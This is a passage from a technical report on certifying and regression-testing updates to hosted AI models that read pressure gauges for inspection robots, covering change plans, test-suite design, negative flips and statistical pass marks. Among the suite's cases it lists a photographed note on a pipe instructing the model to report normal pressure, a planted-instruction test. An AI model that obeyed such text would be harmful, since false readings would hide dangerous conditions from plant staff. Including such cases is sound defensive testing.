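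But the Regulation's wording suggests that expecting some unspecified change isn't enough. It counts digital modifications "foreseen by the manufacturer" as part of a machine's lifetime, and it defines the instructions for use as including information on keeping the machine safe throughout that lifetime. A builder that foresees a change therefore has to tell users how to stay safe when it happens, which it can't do without knowing what will change. CERRE also cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules. The guide's test is whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in the initial risk assessment, and an email to customers two years after the sale can't alter that assessment.

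The second argument is stronger, because otherwise one sentence in a manual would exempt every future update, however dangerous. The builder can plan for updates without predicting the next model's weights. It can assess what would happen if the model got worse at each of its tasks, and set conditions that every version has to meet before use. For a robot that detects people, one condition might be that a new version must stop for a kneeling person in a fixed series of tests. Whether a version is within what the builder planned for then depends on whether it meets the conditions, not on how far ahead the supplier announced it.

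Approval is weaker here than at the FDA, because most machine builders assess their own products and nobody outside the company has to read the plan. Where a notified body must be involved, it would make sense for the builder to submit the plan with the original design and ask which updates the body would accept based on test results alone.

### Making certification faster

Assessors could also repeat the assessment for every update if it took much less time. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, and ABB Robotics are working on this in the ConCerT project. Simula's *Automating the safety testing of manufacturing robots* describes a system that would build safety certification requirements into everyday software development. The system combines cloud simulations with tests on physical robots, including deliberately introduced faults, and uses AI to generate, run and assess the test scenarios.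 The project aims to cut the certification of a single module from about 11 days of manual work to one or two, starting with ABB's painting robots.

These figures are targets, and the announcement reports no certified module or measured saving, so a builder can't yet base a schedule on them. ABB is also working with its own robots, whereas a builder that rents a model can't inspect or repair it. Faster testing would still help such a builder, particularly when a supplier gives only 16 days' notice.

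### Plans for a model that someone else controls

IMVARIA could describe its change in advance because it owned the old version, decided what to add and trained the addition itself. A machine builder that used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April had no comparable way to describe ER 2, which Google released in July. The supplier may change the architecture, training data and abilities of the model together, for reasons unrelated to reading gauges. Khan and Saeed note the same problem in hospitals, where a supplier can alter a model's clinical behaviour without the hospital doing anything.

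This fits badly with the FDA's approach. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement", and a new hosted model can amount to that. The obstacle is more the lack of control over the model than the model's type. In 2025, for example, the FDA cleared a tool that the company Aidoc built on its own foundation model to flag rib fractures. A machine builder can gain similar control by running an open model on its own servers and doing any further training itself. It can then write a plan much like IMVARIA's.

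A builder without that control can still write a plan based on results, which allows any new version to run if it accepts the same photographs, does the same job and passes the same tests. However, the assessor then no longer knows what changed. A description such as "adds lung capacity as an input" would help the assessor decide where to look for side effects. Without one, the assessor has to rely on the tests to reveal them all.

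That is feasible for 240 known gauges, which staff can photograph in fog, glare and darkness. It is much less feasible for a model that plans a robot's tasks or moves an arm near people, because nobody can list every situation that will arise. A plan based on results therefore suits narrow advisory work with independent protective layers, but it is a poor basis for letting a supplier replace a model that performs a safety function.

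### A sample plan for the plant

The plan below is for the gauge reader at the plant with 12 robots. The operator approves it once, and the builder and integrator sign it. The numbers are illustrative, because suitable pass marks depend on the danger at each gauge and how many tests the plant can run.

The permitted changes are a new model version from the same supplier and changes to the instructions, image preparation, response format or serving software. The task remains reading the 240 listed gauges and advising the control room.

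| Required test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Check the version | The identifier returned with every test reading matches the supplier's notice |
| Run the old and new versions on stored photographs of all 240 gauges | No dangerous miss that the old version avoided; no more wrong readings in total than the last accepted version or the first one; an engineer reviews every negative flip |
| Read every gauge that has two scales | Every reading uses the scale in which the site stores the limit |
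| Read fogged, dirty and hidden dials | The new version guesses no more often than the old one |
| Send an out-of-limit photograph from each robot | All 12 reports reach the control room within two minutes |
| Feed live photographs to the new version for two weeks without using its answers | It reports every out-of-limit condition that the old version or a manual check finds |
| Return to the old version once before release | The old version and its matching settings work again |

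**Outside the plan:**

- a different supplier, or an update that the supplier won't describe
- a new type of gauge
- any gauge where the report is the only warning, such as the one on the seal-oil tank
- any control over valves or the robot's movement, or any connection to the hardwired trip
- a decision to cancel manual rounds because the model reads well
- an update that fails any test

If a change falls outside what was approved in advance, the old version stays in service or staff read the gauges by hand. The operator carries out a new impact analysis and checks whether the law requires a new assessment.

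**Expiry:** after 12 months or three updates, whichever comes first.

The version that confuses psi with bar would fail the test of gauges with two scales. Without that test, the two weeks of live photographs would probably still expose the fault. At a normal pressure of 140 psi, the old version would return 140 and the new one about 9.7, and an engineer comparing the two would see the difference on the first round. The comparison has to include normal readings because the pressure may never exceed its limit during those two weeks.

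The plan requires comparing each new version with both the first accepted version and the latest one, because small losses add up. If the plant allowed each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by five points over five updates even though every update passed. When a company wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with a change plan, the FDA similarly requires a comparison with the version from before any planned changes. For the same reason, CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically reassessing a series of small updates as a whole. The plant can do so at the expiry date.

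An update can also pass every test in the plan and still cause problems in other systems. In a hypothetical hospital example from CERRE, the provider of a surgical risk score recalibrates it under a declared plan. A separate system that uses the score to decide how closely to watch patients after surgery may then become less reliable, although nobody has changed that system. If the plant's maintenance software uses the gauge readings to predict when a pump will fail, the operator should add that software to the tests before approving the plan. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that even a permitted change can alter how far the control room should rely on the readings. The shift therefore still needs its briefing before the new version goes live.

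## Building the regression suite

The operator's plan relies on stored photographs, which can expose a fault only if at least one of them triggers it. Staff need months to collect good photographs, so they should start long before the supplier announces an update. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, reports that four in five migrations from a retired model happened after it became unavailable, and that late migrations were more common when the supplier gave less notice. The plant can't run the accepted version for comparison once it is unavailable, so it should run that version on the whole suite beforehand and save every output.

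### Choosing the cases

The first cases come from the hazard analysis, the plant's record of what could go wrong and how serious it would be. For each gauge, an engineer works out which wrong reading would hide a dangerous condition and looks for photographs that might produce it. For the seal-oil tank, these are photographs of low levels that the model could mistake for normal ones. For the gauge with two scales, they include photographs showing 160 psi, which the model might return as 11.

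The next tests come from past incidents and near misses, including those at other sites, because they can reveal mistakes the engineers might never have imagined. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a frozen suite that combines core tasks with earlier failures. Whenever testers find a new weakness, they turn it into a repeatable test.

Ordinary readings make up most of the suite, since losing one percentage point of accuracy would add about 115 wrong readings a day across the fleet. Staff also need photographs taken in fog, glare and darkness, and photographs of shaking needles. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on videos of moving gauges and concluded that the models weren't reliable enough for safety-critical monitoring. Newer models may do better, but a plant with pulsating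 pumps should check that its model can read moving needles.

Other cases should use damaged or misleading inputs, such as a black frame, a half-transferred file, an image of the neighbouring gauge, or a note on the pipe with an instruction to report normal pressure. For some of these, the model should decline to give a reading.

The plant's suite could look like this:

| Group | Images | Main purpose |
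|---|---|---|
| Out-of-limit readings, including 40 from gauges with two scales | 600 | Find dangerous misses |
| Clear dials within limits | 3,600 | Measure ordinary accuracy and false alarms |
| Readable dials within limits in fog, glare, darkness or vibration | 1,000 | Find conditions in which the new version is worse |
| Unreadable, hidden or missing dials | 600 | Check that the model declines |
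| Other past misreadings and near misses | 200 | Check that old faults haven't returned |
| **Total** | **6,000** | |

The suite averages 25 images per gauge, but gauges where an error would be most dangerous should get more. Out-of-limit readings make up a tenth of the suite but are far rarer in normal operation, where whole days may pass without one. The overall score therefore doesn't estimate accuracy in service, so staff should report each group's score separately.

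Photographs of out-of-limit readings are hard to get because the plant tries to avoid such conditions. During maintenance, technicians can isolate a gauge and raise its pressure with a hand pump while the robot photographs the dial. They can also set up a spare gauge of the same type on a bench. Moving the needle with image-editing software takes less work, but the edited image may be easier or harder to read than a real one. The suite should record how staff made each image, and it should use unedited photographs for the gauges that would be most dangerous to misread.

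### Labelling the images

Two instrument technicians should each read every photograph without seeing the other's answer or any model's. If their readings differ by no more than half the smallest division on the dial, the midpoint becomes the label. Otherwise a third technician reads the photograph and discusses it with them. If they still can't agree, the image goes in the group where the model should decline to give a reading, because discarding such images would make the suite easier than the photographs the model has to read in the plant.

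A calibrated sensor on the same pipe can reveal a labelling mistake, but the label has to record what the dial shows. If the needle sticks at 6 bar while the true pressure is 9 bar, the correct label is 6 bar. A better gauge reader wouldn't detect this fault, because it is in the gauge itself.

The old version's answers should never serve as labels. If the old version always misread a certain dial, a new version that read it correctly would appear to have got worse. Zhou also recommends separating the people who develop a feature from those who validate it. At the plant, an engineer who has spent a month adjusting the model's instructions shouldn't settle disputes about whether its answers are right.

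### Keeping the images from the supplier

A supplier that trains its model on the test images can raise the score without making the model better at reading new photographs. This is hard to rule out with a hosted model because every test run sends the images to the supplier. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the images or training on them, and the plant should run its tests from a separate account. The labels can stay on site, although the supplier could label the images itself.

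It is safer to hold back entire inspection rounds than a random selection of photographs. A robot photographs the same gauge every six hours, so random selection can leave an almost identical copy of a suite image among the plant's ordinary readings.

A supplier may make sharing operating data a condition of using the service. Sharing may benefit the plant, since a model trained on its gauges will probably read them better, but it also gives the supplier pictures very similar to the test images. The operator can ask to exclude certain rounds from the shared data. If the supplier refuses, the most trustworthy test images are those staff take after the supplier has finished training the new version. A new version that does much better on old images than on comparable fresh ones has probably learned from the old ones.

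### Negative flips

A better average can hide new errors because it shows only the difference between what an update fixes and what it breaks. The negative flip rate measures the breakage directly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined it as:

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong ÷ all cases

The positive flip rate is the share of cases in which the old version was wrong and the new one is right. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. An update can therefore gain three percentage points of accuracy by fixing 3% of cases and breaking none, or by fixing 13% and breaking 10%.

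Some researchers divide the number of negative flips by only the cases the old version got right, as Sheng and Lu (2026) do in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. This gives a much higher rate when the old version was poor. In *MUSCLE*, Apple's researchers Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tested two successive small language models, Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, on school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 3.41% to 30.02%. Negative flips occurred on 2.01% of all problems, but these were 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved. Before comparing its own rate with a supplier's, the plant should check that both use the same denominator.

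Yan and colleagues at Amazon showed how easily flips arise by comparing two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy.

Focal distillation reduces negative flips by penalising the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on images the old model got right. In one experiment it cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

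Echterhoff and colleagues found the same problem in language models they had adapted to particular tasks. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers were negative flips. They then trained a small add-on for the new model. Training made the add-on's predictions more like the new model's where it predicted the right word, and more like the old model's elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. Both remedies require training the model, so an operator that rents a hosted model can't use them.

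To account for randomness in models' answers, Cacioli's later study, *Beyond the Mean* (2026), put the same 2,000 questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher on average. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, improving in economics, law and psychology but declining in physics. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give good reliability.

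Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same pattern in much stronger commercial models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the probability of a right answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be explained by chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, by 1.9 to 7.3 points, but 5.0% to 8.3% of questions became reliably worse. A single run of each version showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable declines they found across all comparisons. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so the share of questions that become reliably worse may be smaller on routine work. The plant should still run every image several times on each version.

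Flips can also come from updates that seem only to add something. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that adding categories to an image classifier leaves less room between the existing ones, so a small shift can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. The same could happen to a model that reads gauges when it is trained on new kinds of instrument. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips when developers replace only the component that finds documents for a language model. This would matter to a plant whose model looks up gauge limits in a manual.

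### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

A badly chosen set of cases can make a change in behaviour look like a collapse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in identifying whether a number was prime fell from 98% to 2%, as Confino reported for Fortune in *Over just a few months* (2023).

Every number in that test was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Normal Tech, 2023) attributes the result largely to this choice. It reports that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up entirely of primes, that change lowers the score from nearly perfect to nearly zero without any loss of mathematical ability.

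Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answered "prime" or always answered "composite" would score 50%, so the June figure supports the critics, but the March version seems to have done more than guess, at least in the revised test. Even so, a lower score on one wording of a question can't establish that the model has lost an ability, since a different wording might still bring it out.

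The plant sends the same instruction with every photograph. If the new version no longer reads the right scale when given that instruction, the control room misses the warning, even if a different instruction would have worked. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who warns that a whole application can start to misbehave when the model beneath it changes its behaviour. Knowing whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour helps the builder choose a repair. If only the behaviour has changed, the builder can try rewording the instruction and then run the suite again.

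The dispute also explains why the plant needs both normal and out-of-limit readings in its suite. A version that always returned a typical pressure would score very well on normal readings alone.

### When the right answer is no answer

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

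These rates show that declining to answer is a separate property from accuracy and can change with the model. For instance, Google's coming switch from Argon to Carbon will introduce a model that guessed almost three times as often in this test. A customer who measured only accuracy on readable dials wouldn't notice such a change. The test questions didn't involve dials, however, so the rates don't predict how a model will handle a fogged gauge.

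When the dial is unreadable, the plant should count any number the model returns as wrong, even if it matches the true pressure. A model that returns the usual value will often be right by luck, but it will be wrong when the pressure is unusual. When the dial is readable, the plant should count a blank as a failure. The failure is minor if the site software sends someone to look, but it is a dangerous miss if the software ignores blanks and the pressure was out of limits.

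A version that always declined to give a reading would pass all 600 tests that show unreadable dials, so each of those images needs a counterpart that shows the same gauge in a readable state. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that answer questions about images. It adds a veto that replaces doubtful answers with refusals, sets the veto's threshold to limit how many correct answers are lost, and measures that loss with the negative flip rate. The plant should measure the same rate when an update makes its gauge reader more cautious.

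### Scoring numbers, text and actions

Ordinary software can score a gauge reading by extracting the number and unit, comparing them with the label, and checking whether the system sent a report to the control room. It needs to check the report separately because a small error can matter near a limit. If the limit is 150 psi and the true pressure is 151, a reading of 149 may be accurate enough, but it still stops the system from reporting that the pressure is over the limit.

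The suite also needs a rule for scoring answer format. Xu and Wu scored one test of following detailed instructions both strictly and loosely, with the loose score ignoring surface differences in format. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. If the plant's software accepts only a bare number and the model returns "about 6.2 bar", the control room gets nothing, so the strict score should decide acceptance. The builder can use the loose score to help judge whether a small software change would solve the problem.

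Text such as a description of a leak is harder to score. Echterhoff and colleagues measured how many words a model's summary shared with a reference summary and counted any decline as a negative flip. By that measure, almost half the summaries got worse from Llama 1 to Llama 2, although the average score hardly changed. Many of those declines may have been harmless changes of wording. The measure can also miss a serious error, since "oil is leaking from the flange" and "no oil is leaking from the flange" share nearly all their words. It is better to list the facts that a correct description must contain, such as whether there is a leak and where, and score each one separately.

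Testers often ask another language model to do this marking. This is quick, but an update can change the judge model too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge how well search results fit a query. When the researchers replaced a judge with a newer version and kept the prompt, it lost some of its earlier abilities, and how much it lost depended heavily on the prompt. Going back to the older version could cause even more regressions than the upgrade had. An operator that updates its judge and its gauge reader together can't tell which one caused a change in the scores. The operator should pin the judge's version, compare its marks with those of human experts, and rescore the old answers whenever the judge changes. A person should check every case that could involve a dangerous miss.

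For a model that moves a robot, the score depends on a physical result. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines automatic checkers in simulated tests of robot manipulation. One benchmark ended each attempt as soon as its checker registered success. When the researchers let the robot continue and applied a checker they had verified, success counts fell on seven of the eight tasks and rose on the other. An average over all tasks would have partly hidden both kinds of error.

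*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated check of whether a real robot has grasped an object can miss whatever the check's sensors don't detect. The test should therefore continue after the apparent success, confirm that the object stays where it belongs, and separately record events that must never happen, such as the robot entering a forbidden area.

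Tests of robots also need repeated trials. When Sheng, Jiang and colleagues reran failed attempts at a simulated hammering task without changing the model, 43.2% succeeded (*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, 2026). One new failure after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update caused it.

### Choosing tests when a full run costs too much

The plant can run its whole suite before each release. Three runs of 6,000 images come to 18,000 requests, about a day and a half of the fleet's normal traffic. But a builder trying 20 wordings of an instruction would need 360,000 requests, and tests with real robots cost far more per case.

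In conventional software, engineers often trace which parts of the program a change affects and run only the tests for those parts. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to robots made of separately trained modules. Tracing the program code selected no tests, because only the weights had changed, while tracing the weight files selected every test, because every update changes them.

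The researchers then tested a less demanding method, which they call an atomic-quality probe. In a simulation, two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole in four phases: reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Each phase had its own module, and the researchers trained four versions of each. In the probe, one module controls the whole task alone, and the researchers record how often it succeeds. One reaching module succeeded in 88% of attempts, and none of the other 15 modules exceeded 32%.

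The next experiment consisted of 48 single-module swaps, with the complete robot tested before and after each swap from the same 100 starting positions. Adding the strong reaching module raised the robot's success rate by up to 55 percentage points, and removing it lowered the rate by up to 59. Across all swaps of reaching modules, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The selection method relies on the probe when the old and new modules' results differ by at least 10 points, and otherwise tests the complete robot. It required full tests for 24 of the 48 swaps. It made the right decision for 39 swaps (81.25%), compared with 36 (75%) for testing the complete robot every time. The researchers counted 24 of the 48 swaps as regressions, of which the selection method missed 9 and full testing missed 12.

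Full testing did worse only because its rule for accepting a swap allowed the success rate to fall by almost five points, and all 12 missed regressions were within that allowance. The tests had measured the declines, and a stricter rule would have rejected those swaps. The 50% saving doesn't count the testing needed to probe the modules. If each of the 16 modules needs 100 attempts, the saving on these 48 swaps is closer to 17%, though it would grow as engineers reused the results.

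The method missed 9 of 24 regressions, which is too many for a safety decision. It also needs modules that engineers can test separately, and a gauge reader has none.

A plant also cannot reliably predict which images' results will flip after an update. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's output, in six updates of small open models. The old model's low confidence was a fairly good guide on one multiple-choice test but often close to useless on programming tasks. No sign worked best across all updates.

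That leaves the consequences of an error as the best basis for choosing. For a quick check, the plant could run the 600 out-of-limit images, the 200 past misreadings and one clear image of each of the 240 gauges, a total of 1,040. If a version fails, the builder can reject it without further testing, but if it passes, it still has to go through the full suite.

*Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) describes a robot agent that revised its own code. The researchers found that a higher score on selected tests didn't establish that earlier successful programs would still work. With one revision, a check that stopped the robot's movement prevented a saved program from setting down a mug. The same program succeeded when the researchers bypassed only that check. They now tell the agent to test the failure it is trying to fix, related cases, and earlier successes that the change might affect.

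### Retiring and renewing cases

Staff should retire an image when the plant replaces the gauge or changes the camera position, because the image no longer matches what the robot's camera will capture. If only the limit changes, they can keep the image and correct its label.

Easy images are also less useful, because images that every version reads correctly don't help the plant choose between good versions. When Xu and Wu sampled 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used test, 28 were either almost always right or almost always wrong for every model they studied. The plant can remove some easy images of unimportant gauges, but it should keep those of critical gauges, because an update could make the model misread even easy images.

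Repeated use can also make a suite less reliable if its failures guide changes to the prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves its software to a new model. Its engineers rewrite prompts until every case in one set of tests passes, then run a separate set and use any failures there to add new cases to the first. The first such migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. However, the prompts may become fitted to both sets, because failures in the second also guide the tuning. At the plant, the builder should adjust instructions using other photographs and keep the 6,000 for deciding on acceptance.

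Replacing 1,500 images a year would renew the suite every four years while keeping each group the same size. Each edition needs its own number, and the old and new model versions must run on the same edition, or a change in the images could look like a change in the model. The plant should archive retired images with their labels and the model's answers, because an accident investigator may want to know what the accepted version had passed. Whenever staff add a batch, they should run the current version on it immediately, before the supplier can withdraw that version.

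## Setting the pass mark and the number of tests

Once the plant has its photographs, it has to decide which results are good enough to accept an update. Suppose staff run the old and new versions once on the 600 out-of-limit images, where the system should send a report every time. The old version misses 12 of them (2%) and the new version misses 9 (1.5%). Because both versions read the same images, staff can also count how the results changed:

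| | Old version reports it | Old version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version reports it | 581 | 10 | 591 |
| New version misses it | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 588 | 12 | 600 |

### Is the new version worse overall?

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 17 images on which the versions differ, because the other 583 don't help to decide which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 17 images would be equally likely to favour either one. Ten favoured the new version and seven favoured the old. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 63% of the time (p = 0.63), so the improvement could easily be luck.

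The test could just as easily miss a real decline. With 17 disagreements, the split has to reach 13 to 4 before the p-value falls below 5%. If a plant accepted every update that showed no statistically significant decline, it would accept some bad ones, and it would accept more of them if it tested fewer images.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update instead. The plant first sets a margin, which is the largest increase in the miss rate it will tolerate, and accepts the update only if the data rule out a larger increase. With a margin of one percentage point, the calculation is:

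difference in miss rate = (7 − 10) ÷ 600 = −0.5 percentage points

standard error = √(7 + 10 − (7 − 10)² ÷ 600) ÷ 600 = 0.687 percentage points

upper 95% limit = −0.5 + 1.645 × 0.687 = 0.63 percentage points

The limit is below one point, so the update passes. It would also pass at 97.5% confidence, where the limit is 0.85.

A margin of one percentage point would let the miss rate rise from 2% to 3%, which means 50% more dangerous misses. A margin ten times smaller would need about 100 times as many images. Even for a one-point margin, 600 images are rather few, because a new version exactly as good as the old one would pass only about two times in five. This one passed because it did slightly better than the old version on the test images.

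### Where the new misses are

The picture changes when staff separate the gauges with two scales from the rest:

| Images | Old version misses | New version misses | Fixed | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from gauges with two scales | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 560 others | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The new version is much better on the other gauges. On gauges with two scales, it misses 17.5% of the 40 images, and with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 33%. All seven changes went in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 times (p = 0.016).

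The update fails because the plant's plan requires the model to use the right scale every time and forbids any dangerous miss that the old version avoided. The overall test did not reveal the problem because only a fifteenth of the images show gauges with two scales, so gains on the other images outweighed the losses. The overall result depends partly on how staff chose the images. If they had included 100 images of two-scale gauges, the same 17.5% rate would have produced 17 or 18 new misses and the overall count would have got worse.

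### A pass mark for each hazard

How low the miss rate has to be depends on how often the dangerous condition arises and what else would catch it. For each gauge, the plant can estimate:

unnoticed events per year = dangerous conditions per year × model's miss rate × failure rate of any other safeguard

Suppose the level in the seal-oil tank falls below its limit once every two years, and the plant is willing to let this go unnoticed once in 1,000 years. If the model's report is the only warning, the model may miss at most 1 low level in 500. If the plant also installs a level alarm that fails 1 time in 100, the model may miss 1 in 5. The alarm relaxes the requirement a hundredfold, and most model updates could not reduce the miss rate by that much.

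The multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. That is reasonable for a float switch and a camera, but not for two AI models that read the same photograph. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that an input that one program fails on is probably difficult, so a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, combining several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

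False alarms need a separate pass mark. A rate of 1% would send about 115 false reports a day to the control room. If only five a day are acceptable, the rate has to stay below about 1 in 2,300. The suite is too small to establish that, but the two weeks of live photographs will contain about 161,000 readings.

### Testing many groups of gauges

Staff could keep dividing the images by type of gauge, weather, robot and time of day. If they tested 20 separate groups at the 5% level, an update that changed nothing could fail at least one test up to 64% of the time.

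The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%. The seven new misses have a p-value of 1.6%, so they would not count as significant, and the plant would overlook the fault it most needed to find.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a less wasteful method to compare robot models. Its software gives each comparison a share of the permitted error and, once that comparison is settled, passes the share to the remaining ones. In the extreme version, known as fixed-sequence testing, the first test gets the full 5% and the next gets it only if the first reaches a decision. A plant that had put gauges with two scales first would have found the decline significant, but it would have had to write down the order before seeing any results.

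These corrections guard against wrongly finding a difference, which usually leads to nothing worse than a second check by the plant. For the most dangerous gauges, wrongly accepting a bad update is the more serious mistake, so the plant can require the update to pass a non-inferiority test or meet a fixed pass mark in every group. This requirement needs no correction, because an update that is unacceptable in one group must still pass that group's test, and further tests only make acceptance harder. However, good updates will fail more often by chance.

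### When the same image gets different answers

The plan's ban on new dangerous misses is hard to apply to a model whose answers vary from run to run. Suppose both versions miss each of the same 20 difficult images one time in ten. If staff run each version once, about 85% of the time they will see the new version miss at least one image that the old version caught, even though the two versions have the same miss rate.

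Staff should therefore rerun every image that flips, perhaps 20 times on each version. If the old version misses it twice and the new one three times, there is no sign of a real change, though the gauge may need another safeguard because neither version reads the image reliably. If the old version never misses it and the new one misses it 18 times, the change is real. The plant has to set the number of reruns and the decision rule in advance, because otherwise staff could rerun an image until it passed and get almost any update accepted.

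Scoring each image by the majority of three answers works for ordinary accuracy, but it can hide a dangerous miss. An image the model misses in one run out of three would count as correct, even though in service the robot runs the model only once. For dangerous gauges, a miss in any run should count against the version, and both versions should get the same number of runs.

Running 600 images three times still tests the model on only 600 images. The repeat runs give staff more information about how consistently the model reads those images, but little about how it will read others.

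### What a perfect score establishes

Suppose the supplier corrects the fault and the next version reports every out-of-limit image. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of getting n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

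For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995, so the plant needs about 3,000 cases without a miss. The 95% means that a version with that miss rate or worse would pass at most 5% of the time. To allow one miss and make the same claim, the plant needs about 4,740 cases, and it has to choose that rule before testing starts.

A perfect score on the 600 images would support a miss rate below 1 in 200, but on the 40 images from gauges with two scales it would support only a rate below about 7%. To support a miss rate below 1 in 500 for the seal-oil tank, staff would need about 1,500 different photographs of that tank at a low level. With the independent alarm installed, they would need 14 photographs.

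The rule also requires independent tests, and photographs of the same gauge often aren't independent. If staff collect 3,000 images by taking 12 or 13 of each gauge, a model that can't read a particular dial may fail on every image of it. In the worst case, the 3,000 images count as only 240 independent tests, and the lowest miss rate the plant can claim is about 1 in 80.

The safety standard IEC 61508 includes an advisory annex with similar arithmetic for software that already exists. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its figures. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. Some functions act only when something goes wrong, and the annex counts how often they have worked. For functions that work continuously, it counts hours. These are the figures for 95% confidence:

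| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Demands without failure | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
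| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

A perfect score on 600 images is not enough for a plant to claim level 1. Staff chose those images and staged some of them, so they aren't a random sample of the out-of-limit conditions that will arise in service. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop a safety function, and the supplier of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have followed them.

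### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

The hourly figures follow from the same reasoning. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), so 95% confidence that the rate is below λ requires about 3 ÷ λ hours without a dangerous failure.

Suppose the plant relied on a model to stop its robots before they walked into people. Running day and night, the 12 robots accumulate 105,120 hours a year. They would need more than 28 years without a dangerous failure to reach the 3 million hours for level 1. Level 2 would take 285 years, whereas Google offered Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 for 139 days.

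A machine builder with 1,000 robots could collect 3 million hours in about four months, so the lowest level may be achievable. But all the robots would have to run the same version in similar conditions, and somebody would have to notice every failure. The builder would need more than three years to collect enough hours for level 2.

Aviation requirements are far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

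Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of improving reliability to data from six programs. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the remaining faults show up more and more rarely.

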